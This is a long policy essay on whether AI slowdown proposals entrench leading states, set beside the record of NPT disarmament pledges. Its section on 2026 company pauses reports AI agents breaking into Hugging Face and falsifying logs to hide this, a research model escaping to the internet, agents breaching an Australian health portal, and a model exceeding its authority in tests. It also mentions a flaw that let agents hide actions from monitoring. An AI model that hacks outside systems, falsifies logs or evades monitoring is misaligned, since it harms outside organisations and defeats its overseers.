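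Even if the phase-out worked perfectly, the leaders would keep their models. The new chips could run only approved models, and at the start many of the best candidates would be American, with some Chinese models close behind. Some chips could have a particular model's weights built into the circuits. Eichengreen and colleagues warn in Mint that the developers "could become privileged monopolists" unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. OpenAI could no longer train a successor to Astra, but Astra would also have no newer rival for about ten years.

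China could gain from trading hardware for a frozen market in this way, because it would lose fewer chips and already has good models. India has no model near the frontier and might spend the decade running American or Chinese models, although it would not fall further behind in training. Corin would be in the same position as India, but with less bargaining power.

Eichengreen and colleagues briefly suggest one possible way around this. With enough cooperation, countries could set up internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. If Indian or Kenyan researchers had a guaranteed share of the time there, they could work on better hardware than most of them can afford now. But the value of a preserve would depend on who allocated the time and whether the results could become products.

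The pause would also shift power towards countries in the chip supply chain. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, relies on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. Fithian thinks a handful of governments could cut off the supply of new chips. China has come closest to building the whole chain at home but still needs foreign components. After the pause, a country's ability to resume training might therefore depend less on the chips it once had than on whether the Dutch and their partners would sell to it.

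### Plans that bind only the two leaders

Some proposals outside the treaties place stricter duties on the leading states, but some of those duties have little to do with the race. Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened a dialogue between American and Chinese security experts since 2019. In September 2026, two participants published recommendations for both governments, as The Straits Times reported in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Neither government has endorsed them.

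Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also called for protection of energy, finance and healthcare systems, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents.

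These duties would fall only on the United States and China. They could prevent a malfunction from starting a war, which would benefit everyone, but they concern how the two countries use AI against each other. The reported recommendations would not stop a training run or remove a chip, and Sisson's rule on cyberattacks would protect the two leaders' infrastructure but not that of other countries, such as Brazil. The duties therefore neither answer the entrenchment charge nor strengthen it.

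AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a much more intrusive scheme. American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to frontier AI companies and could read their internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could then enforce fine-grained limits, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. The companies would have to reveal a great deal to a rival state, and leaks might narrow the gap between the two leaders. Other countries would have no inspectors of their own and would learn nothing from such leaks.

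Some proposals would restrict AI companies before any treaty is in place. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Futures Project, lists as its first option a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce the pause by making companies use all their compute for inference. The group treats this as a stopgap until there are rules under which training could resume.

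Two of its writers, Larsen and Dean (2026), later proposed a less drastic version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want companies to disclose how they use their chips, have an independent auditor check the figures, and move capacity away from work that makes models more capable. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for such work. They estimate that capping this share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to prepare a lasting agreement. They name MIRI's as one candidate.

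The effect of such a cap on the gap between states depends on which of them accept it. Suppose Arden's companies have a million chips and Belmar's have 100,000, and both use 64 per cent of them to make models more capable. That is 640,000 chips against 64,000. If both states accept a 15 per cent cap, their duties are equal and the figures fall to 150,000 and 15,000, so Arden's lead is still ten to one. If only Arden accepts it, Arden has 150,000 chips against Belmar's 64,000, a lead of a little over two to one. Defenders of limits have this second kind of restraint in mind when they say the leaders should go first, but it would be much harder to persuade Arden to accept it because it shrinks Arden's lead.

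Larsen and Dean would move the other 490,000 chips held by Arden's companies to uses such as safety research and serving customers. In their illustrative reallocation, the share of capacity serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. That could give users in lagging states cheaper or faster access, and bring more revenue to the companies that already have the best models.

### Benefit sharing as payment for restraint

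A lagging state that accepts a ceiling gives up a chance to build its own frontier AI. Leaders could compensate it with computing power, access to their models or part of their revenue. The right amount depends on how good that chance was. Corin was never going to train at 10^27 operations, so modest compensation might leave it better off than it would be without a treaty. Belmar expected to match Arden's record within a year, so it would want far more.

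One objection is that leading states can take back the access they grant. The US government showed how quickly in mid-2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its newest models. Countries like India already depend on foreign models, and a treaty right would be harder to cancel than a commercial contract. But without a treaty, an Indian company that lost access could try to train a larger model of its own. A low ceiling would make that illegal, so India would be giving up this alternative in return for access.

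Some benefits are harder to take back than others. A company can switch off online access to a model in minutes. A government can stop sharing revenue too, but the recipient keeps what it has already received, and may have spent it on power stations or universities that remain useful. Chips on a country's own territory are harder still to take back, unless the supplier can disable them. Koopmanschap and Barten list such shut-off switches among the controls in Aguirre's plan and in *A Narrow Path*. The switches are meant for safety, but they would let the supplier revoke a gift of chips almost as easily as online access to a model.

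Model weights are the hardest to take back because the recipient can copy them. This makes people worried about dangerous AI reluctant to share them, since a recipient with enough training-capable chips could develop the model further or remove its safeguards.

Inference-only chips might ease this conflict. A chip with an approved model built into its circuits could run in Lagos for as long as it lasted, whatever Washington decided, if it did not need regular permission from its maker. If Krueger is right that a stolen chip of this kind could not advance the frontier, a donated one could not either. The model would also go out of date more slowly during a pause, because nobody would be training a better one. The recipient could still misuse the model, and would learn little about building its own. Eichengreen and colleagues discuss these chips as a product that a pause would make more profitable,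 not as aid, but a treaty could promise each member a certain number of them.

Published research is another benefit that nobody can withdraw. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, has suggested that the United States and China jointly declare work on AI alignment and control "an existentially important public good" and share it openly. The two countries would give up little and would benefit from each other's results. The research would help a country that trains its own models more than one that only buys them, so it would do little to compensate Corin for its restraint.

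A treaty could make any of these benefits more dependable by fixing amounts and dates, which Miotti's Article VII does not do. For example, a treaty could require the leading states to deliver a set number of chips before the ceiling applies to anyone else. Lagging states would do well to insist on early delivery, because they have the most bargaining power before they consent.

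## What leading AI companies and governments held back in 2026

No government has adopted any of these plans, so leaders' restraint so far has been voluntary. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work after AI models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. The American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI risks, but not to build less.

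### The company pauses

From July 11 to 13, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could hack, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that there were nearly 700 agents and that they falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and its successes shape its later behaviour. The two-week pause, announced on August 18, covered the training that prepares OpenAI's newest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run until August 28, as it explained in *Path to Astra*.

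A second pause followed on September 20, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run, and then all training and testing of its most capable models, along with any work in which they used tools. AP linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws, resumed on October 1, and announced the restart on October 23.

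OpenAI decided by itself that the repairs were good enough. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed its internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by October 22, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

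OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised on September 28.

Anthropic held back after similar break-ins. On July 30 it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

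| What the company held back | How long | What came before | Who decided when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run until August 28 | The attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | A research model reached the internet | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | The model exceeded its authority in tests | OpenAI |
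| Anthropic: external hacking evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Break-ins at three organisations | Anthropic |

These measures pass the sacrifice test, but the sacrifice was small. If training a model like GPT-6 Astra takes four to six months, as Fithian estimates, 11 days is 6 to 9 per cent of a run. OpenAI also used the lost time for security repairs it needed to make anyway. Customers probably noticed little, because The Tribune quotes the company as resuming "internal inference", which suggests that outside users had kept their access.

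OpenAI's pause might have let a Chinese developer gain a few weeks on the company, at most. The developer would have gained less on the United States as a whole, because the pause did not bind OpenAI's American competitors. Beijing would have had no grounds to complain when the pause ended, because OpenAI had made it no promises.

### Two calls to pace the frontier

On July 28, eight days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It initially had 1,134 signatories (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the programmer Simon Willison later quoted a figure of 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

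The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems improve AI. It does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The signatories want to be able to slow down later, and they think no company or country can do it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each has a reason to defect whatever the other does.

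OpenAI supported the letter in a statement that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The company expects that "at some point in the future" AI may be accelerating so fast that the world will need to pace it. It hopes to contribute to work led by the US government, alongside other companies and open-source developers. The companies gave up nothing by signing the letter, so signing fails the sacrifice test, although the tools could make a real sacrifice possible later. A lagging state might also notice that if the US government and American companies design the tools, they will have a large say in what those tools measure and whom they can slow down.

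Amodei went further on September 12 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies let independent evaluators work inside them.
2. The industry coordinates how fast it advances.
3. Governments cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, promised to match it, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, posted "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

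The first step is useful because outside evaluators embedded in OpenAI could have checked its repairs before training resumed. But embedded evaluators only observe, and a company can admit them without cancelling any training runs. The second and third steps would slow development, and no company can carry them out alone.

### A slowdown that has to preserve a lead

All of this is subject to Amodei's condition that democracies keep their lead over China. He gave his reason in July, when Anthropic published its position on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. According to Willison, he warned that authoritarian states might overtake the United States and build the stronger models, and that people might use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. On this view, if the United States slowed down enough for China to overtake it, the dangerous systems would arrive anyway, and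 an authoritarian government would control the best of them. This is a serious argument, and someone could accept it without caring about American profits, especially since a lead also gives the leader some time to be careful.

But under the condition, the leading state stops holding back before a lagging state can catch up. Suppose Arden is eight months ahead of Belmar and regards two months as the smallest safe lead. Arden could then lose up to six months to a slowdown. Belmar would come six months closer, which is a partial gain under the position test. After that, Arden would have to speed up again, however its safety research was going, and Belmar would stay behind. Belmar's own progress would also shorten the slowdown. If it had already gained four months through better engineering, Arden could give up only two more.

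The chip controls and protections against weight theft that Amodei wants make this worse for Belmar. Suppose they set Belmar back by ten months, so that Arden's lead grows from eight months to 18. Arden now slows down by six months, as before, and Belmar is still 12 months behind, four more than at the start. Arden has made a real sacrifice, but Belmar has lost more from the controls than it gained from the slowdown.

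Anthropic also called in July for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation can help a lagging developer catch up cheaply, but can also amount to copying a competitor's product without permission. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weights models.

Restraint that must preserve the ranking of states cannot answer the charge that AI safety rules entrench the leading ones. Amodei could reply that he would not need this condition if China were under the same verified limit, and his third step, global cooperation, leaves room for that. But the restraint would then depend on limiting China, and a limit on both countries could freeze the American lead.

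The condition is odd for India in a different way. India is a democracy, so Amodei's reason doesn't count against its catching up. Yet the lead he wants democracies to keep belongs to a few American companies. He could make the condition more attractive to India by adding that other democracies should share in the lead, for instance through guaranteed access to chips.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

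Anthropic once had a firmer commitment. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, the company promised to pause training or delay a release if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do, even if competitors kept going.

Keeping such a promise could have been very expensive. According to a press profile reposted on Readwise, Anthropic was rushing to keep up with its rivals and was days away from releasing its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. The profile says this was hardly a good time to slow down, but adds that Amodei had effectively promised to do so when he helped start the company four years earlier.

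Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect on February 24, 2026. It relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and drops the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei later applied much the same condition to countries.

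There was a reasonable case for the change. If one company stops while others continue, the others will build the most capable models and the careful company will lose its influence. *Pacing the Frontier* made a similar point five months later. In August, Anthropic showed that it would still pause some work without a pledge, so the AI newsletter Transformer had been a little premature in headlining its report on the February change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

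The pledge lasted less than two and a half years. Anthropic wrote it, judged when it applied and withdrew it, and nobody outside the company had the right to object. A lagging state that had relied on it, perhaps by postponing a chip purchase, would have had no claim to compensation. Governments can revoke their promises too, but withdrawing from a treaty usually requires notice. It also gives other parties a reason to respond in kind, whereas Anthropic's competitors had little to withdraw in response.

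### Trump's refusal and the White House accord

President Trump has rejected slowing AI development. In mid-September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and on September 26 he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He took the same position on November 19 at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He said that AI called for care because it had some bad elements, but that the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain it and would not let that happen, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

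The Trump administration's main agreement with the companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is its preferred term for AI). Trump signed it on September 29 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

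The accord might make the companies more careful, and an external auditor could review decisions such as OpenAI's restart in October. But none of its reported terms limits training or removes any chips, so by itself it fails the sacrifice test. Other governments are not parties to it, so if OpenAI ignored it, only the White House would have grounds to complain.

### The dialogue with China

The new dialogue on AI between the United States and China is the only channel through which the two leading states might take on obligations to each other. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to start it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that he particularly wanted to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. The first session took place in September during trade talks in the United States,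 according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, at Xi's summit with Trump in Washington, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, listed November 27 as the date of the next session of the US-China AI dialogue. On November 24, Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month. It is unclear whether it took place, and neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December.

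The incident channel is also unfinished. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent getting into websites in the other country without permission would be a likely reason for an alert. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents and then agree on how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

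Bessent has said he also expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In the Caixin commentary, Gilad Abiri wants the dialogue to take up what developers must do before they release a system. Unlike an exchange of best practices, a shared requirement of this kind would bind the two countries' own companies and could delay some releases. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

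By Bessent's account, the two presidents did agree on one rule in Shenzhen, that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. This goes further than a 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The rule also covers only how the two countries use AI in war, and leaves them free to develop as much of it as they like. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent insists that the agreement does not affect the competition and that American companies need to keep their lead.

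### What other states got

While the talks continued, the United States tightened its limits on foreign companies. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in third countries. Shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, but companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A Brazilian company building a data centre in São Paulo may therefore have to wait for American permission that an American company building there would not need.

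The rule's stated purpose is to stop Chinese companies from getting around earlier controls, and the exemption makes some sense if Washington trusts its own companies to check their customers. The exemption is still close to what the entrenchment charge predicts. Brazil is not suspected of building dangerous AI, yet the rule makes it harder for Brazilian companies to compete with American ones in Brazil.

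The rule probably affected the gap between the United States and China more than the company pauses did. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* says the latest restrictions have reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models. The pauses gave Chinese developers a few weeks at most. The rule's long-term effect is harder to predict, because the controls also push China to make its own chips. Alibaba says it is already training its next flagship model on chips designed in-house.

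Chinese officials have welcomed the talks but criticized the chip controls. In September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said that the United Nations should have the central role in a fairer system, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In December he accused Washington of creating a "technological iron curtain". At the Shenzhen summit, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Neither official offered in these statements to slow down Chinese AI. Beijing has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and that developers trained on sensitive data. Those controls would also limit what other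 countries can get, though restrictions on hacking tools are easier to defend than restrictions on chips.

Governments without frontier developers have had little part in these decisions. India's technology ministry saw no reason to pause its own research. A central role for the United Nations would give such countries a voice, but Trump has ruled out global regulation. The accidents have already affected some of them. Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Under the arrangement announced in September, Washington could officially warn Beijing about a similarly serious incident in China. Australia is not part of that arrangement, and it had no say in when OpenAI resumed training.

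## The nuclear disarmament pledges of 1995, 2000 and 2010

The leading states' promises about AI are too new to judge by their results, but promises of nuclear disarmament have a much longer record. Since 1968 most governments have given up the right to build nuclear weapons, partly in return for a promise by the states that already had them to negotiate towards disarmament. Those states made the promise more specific in 1995, 2000 and 2010. Their arsenals shrank a great deal, but the states missed most of the specific targets, and no treaty has limited the two largest arsenals since February 2026.

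### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and now has 191 parties, which it divides into nuclear-weapon states and all others. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published online by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that condition. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons, and it never has. It is hard to think of a purer case of grandfathering, because nothing a country does after 1966 can make it a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

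States in the second class promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The nuclear-weapon states promise not to give their weapons to anyone or help others build them, which they would rarely want to do anyway. Their more demanding promise is in Article VI, the model for Miotti's clause on an AI arms race. It commits every party "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on general and complete disarmament, which would also cover conventional weapons. The article's only timetable is "at an early date", which applies to ending the arms race, not to disarmament.

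The entrenchment charge was already part of these negotiations. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, American officials recorded that the states without nuclear weapons had a "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". American negotiators therefore wanted the treaty to include some duties for the nuclear-weapon states. Roscini writes in *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI* that the nuclear-weapon states resisted any disarmament element, and he calls the resulting Article VI perhaps the most ambiguous in the treaty. Presumably these states could accept a duty to disarm only if it was vague.

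The other parties cannot make it less vague by themselves, because Article VIII requires a majority that includes all five nuclear-weapon states to approve any amendment. But Article X gave the majority one real source of leverage, a conference after 25 years that would decide by majority vote whether the treaty continued indefinitely or only for a further fixed period or periods.

### Three sets of promises

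In New York on May 11, the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995) extended the treaty indefinitely and adopted a set of "Principles and Objectives". These called for negotiators to complete, no later than 1996, a treaty banning all nuclear tests, and to begin talks immediately on a ban on producing fissile material (highly enriched uranium and plutonium) for weapons. The nuclear-weapon states were also to pursue "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. The extension decision refers to these principles in its preamble but does not depend on them, so the other parties would remain bound by the treaty even if the nuclear-weapon states did nothing.

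Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, as promised. It was the only one of the three measures with a firm date and the easiest to promise, since talks had been under way since 1994. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of China, Russia and the United States, according to *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026). The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The ban has still had some effect, since none of the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT has announced a nuclear test explosion after 1996.

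At the next review conference, in 2000, states without nuclear weapons criticised those with them for slow progress. Arms Control Association's *2000 NPT Review Conference Final Document* (2000) reports that they singled out the United States for failing to ratify the test ban and for its missile defence plans. A group of these states, the New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden), led the push for stronger language. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, credits the coalition with securing it.

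The result was a list of thirteen practical steps, which the group reprints in *NPT Review Conference 2000, Final Document (excerpts)* (2000). In the sixth, the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to "accomplish the total elimination of their nuclear arsenals". Other steps set a five-year target for a fissile material treaty, applied a principle of irreversibility to disarmament, and called for regular reports. The seventh called for the arms reduction treaty START II to take effect and for Washington and Moscow to conclude a START III. It also called for "preserving and strengthening" the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, reducing the need for each side to build extra missiles to overcome them.

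President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it did so in June 2002. Russia abandoned START II the next day, and the two countries never concluded START III. The ABM Treaty allowed withdrawal at six months' notice, so the United States had not broken it, but the seventh step had lasted barely two years. Bill Clinton's administration had supported the thirteen steps and Bush's later repudiated them, according to Disarming Conflict's *The NPT Review Conference IV* (2010). The pledge clearly fails the durability test, because a single election was enough to end US support for it.

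The parties tried again in 2010, with Barack Obama in office. The 2010 NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (2010) contains a plan of 64 actions, of which the first 22 concern disarmament. It reaffirms the thirteen steps and the undertaking on total elimination. Much of its language is soft. The nuclear-weapon states "commit to accelerate concrete progress", while other actions merely encourage them to declare surplus fissile material or agree on a reporting form. None of the actions sets a date for removing a warhead. The firmest deadline was 2014, for a report on what the five nuclear-weapon states had done.

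| Pledge | What was due | By when | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty | Finished negotiations (1995); ratification (2000, 2010) | 1996 for the negotiations; no date for ratification | Finished in 1996; not in force |
| Fissile material treaty | An end to production for weapons | Talks to start immediately (1995) and finish within five years (2000) | No treaty |
| ABM Treaty | To preserve and strengthen it (2000) | No date | The United States left in June 2002 |
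| START II and III | Entry into force of one and conclusion of the other (2000) | "As soon as possible" for START III | Neither took effect |
| Arsenal reductions | Progressive cuts (1995); total elimination (2000, 2010) | No date | Large cuts; no American or Russian limits since February 2026 |
| Irreversibility | Cuts that states could not easily undo (2000, 2010) | No date | Mixed: Russia turned weapons uranium into fuel, while Britain raised its warhead ceiling |
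| Reporting | Regular reports (2000); a report on the 2010 actions | 2014 for the latter | All five reported in 2014, mostly repeating public information |

The nuclear-weapon states are only partly to blame for the missing fissile material treaty. The talks are assigned to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, and for years Pakistan has done the most to block them. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT, objects that a ban on new production would leave India with a larger existing stock. Even a state with nuclear weapons can therefore make the entrenchment charge against one that has more material. The nuclear-weapon states could support the ban without giving up much, because some of them had already announced by 2000 that they had stopped production, and they would have kept their existing stocks.

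How irreversible a state's cuts were depended on what it did with the material. Under a deal with the United States, Russia agreed to convert 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons into reactor fuel. The 2000 NPT Review Conference (2000) noted that Russia had converted more than 80 tonnes, and Russia finished in 2013. At 25 kilograms a bomb, 500 tonnes is enough for 20,000. Russia still has thousands of warheads, but power stations have burned that uranium, and replacing it would take years of enrichment. Britain's pledge of October 2010 to reduce its arsenal to no more than 180 warheads was only a policy, and a later government raised the ceiling to 260 in 2021.

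### How two monitors graded the 2010 plan

Two groups tracked the 2010 actions until just before the next review conference. *The NPT Action Plan Monitoring Report* (Gandenberger, Irsten and Acheson, 2015) graded each action green if states were making progress and carrying it out, yellow if there had been limited effort, and red if there was no concrete progress.

| Part of the plan | Green | Yellow | Red |
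|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament (22 actions) | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Non-proliferation (24 actions) | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Peaceful nuclear energy (18 actions) | 11 | 6 | 1 |

The grades come from Reaching Critical Will, a group that campaigns for disarmament and might therefore be expected to mark the nuclear-weapon states severely. It also concedes that verbs such as "encourage" and "facilitate" made progress hard to measure, and that the plan had no clear benchmarks or official monitor. But the second study, by an academic centre with no such campaign, reached a similar view. *Implementation of the Conclusions and Recommendations for Follow-on Actions* (Mukhatzhanova, 2015) describes progress on the disarmament actions as "very limited".

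After Britain's announcement in 2010, none of the five nuclear-weapon states announced another unilateral cut. Obama had concluded that the United States could give up about 500 deployed warheads, but he made the cut conditional on a deal with Russia, which was never reached. All five were modernising their forces. They did deliver the 2014 reports, using a common form with very broad headings. The United States gave the size of its stockpile and the number of warheads it had dismantled, while China described its doctrine at length and gave no figures. The five also spent part of the period writing a glossary of nuclear terms, which Gandenberger and colleagues point out was not among the 64 actions.

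The five governments replied that they had adopted the plan "as a roadmap for long term action". This is hard to refute, because without deadlines a state can delay indefinitely and still claim to be making progress. Mukhatzhanova observes that nobody knew whether "long term" meant years or review cycles. The 2015 conference ended without agreement, so the 2010 actions remained the latest measures the parties had accepted, as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) noted.

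### The end of New START and the 2026 conference

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each of them to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would stay within the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026, and nothing replaced it. Kimball writes that the two countries' arsenals have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972. Russia had offered to respect the old limits for another year if the United States did the same. At the review conference that spring, Russia and China were still urging the United States to consider the offer. As of June, no nuclear-armed states were negotiating limits or reductions with each other.

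Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes the wider setting. China's build-up is accelerating, France has announced an expansion, and the United States has threatened to resume nuclear testing while accusing Russia and China of having tested. China's growth has an awkward implication for AI, where China is also the second power. When the follower is still building and the leader wants both of them to stop, each can accuse the other of evading its responsibilities. Washington argued at the conference that all five states have duties under Article VI and proposed talks among them. Beijing's representative replied that this was an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.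 (By most counts Russia's arsenal is slightly larger.)

The conference ended on May 22 without an agreed outcome, the third failure in a row. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put his final draft to a decision. The immediate obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The 2022 conference had failed after Russia objected to text about the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it occupied, and the 2015 conference after the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

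None of the three conferences collapsed directly over broken disarmament pledges, so it would be wrong to present the failures as a punishment for those breaches. The 2026 drafts are better evidence of how the nuclear-weapon states now regard their promises. Although the five disagreed about almost everything else, they worked together to remove specific commitments. The final draft called on them to engage in "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions". Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) points out that this was weaker than the treaty itself, since Article VI already obliges them to negotiate.

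An early draft also contained a principle central to the 1995 bargain, that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last draft removed or weakened this principle, along with criticism of arsenal expansion and a call for a successor to New START.

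The final text weakened even the reporting duty. Earlier drafts required the nuclear-weapon states to present their national reports in interactive sessions in each review cycle. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that the final text limited this requirement to the next cycle, dropped the interactive discussion and moved the presentations to a "private plenary", which probably meant excluding civil society and international organisations.

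The other parties did win one argument, keeping language in support of the test ban despite American opposition. But the conference adopted no draft, so that language has no standing either. The next review conference is in 2031, 21 years after the parties last agreed on anything of substance.

### Whether Article VI required a result

The nuclear-weapon states have a reasonable defence against the charge that they have done nothing to disarm. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986. The *SIPRI Yearbook 2025* put the total at 12,241 in January 2025, more than 80 per cent lower.

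The timing weakens the defence somewhat. About half of the fall came before the 1995 conference, as the Cold War ended, so the pledges can't have caused that part. Gandenberger and colleagues found that most of the later reductions came from dismantling warheads that were in storage or otherwise out of service. By May 2026 the total was rising again, according to UN Geneva's *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026).

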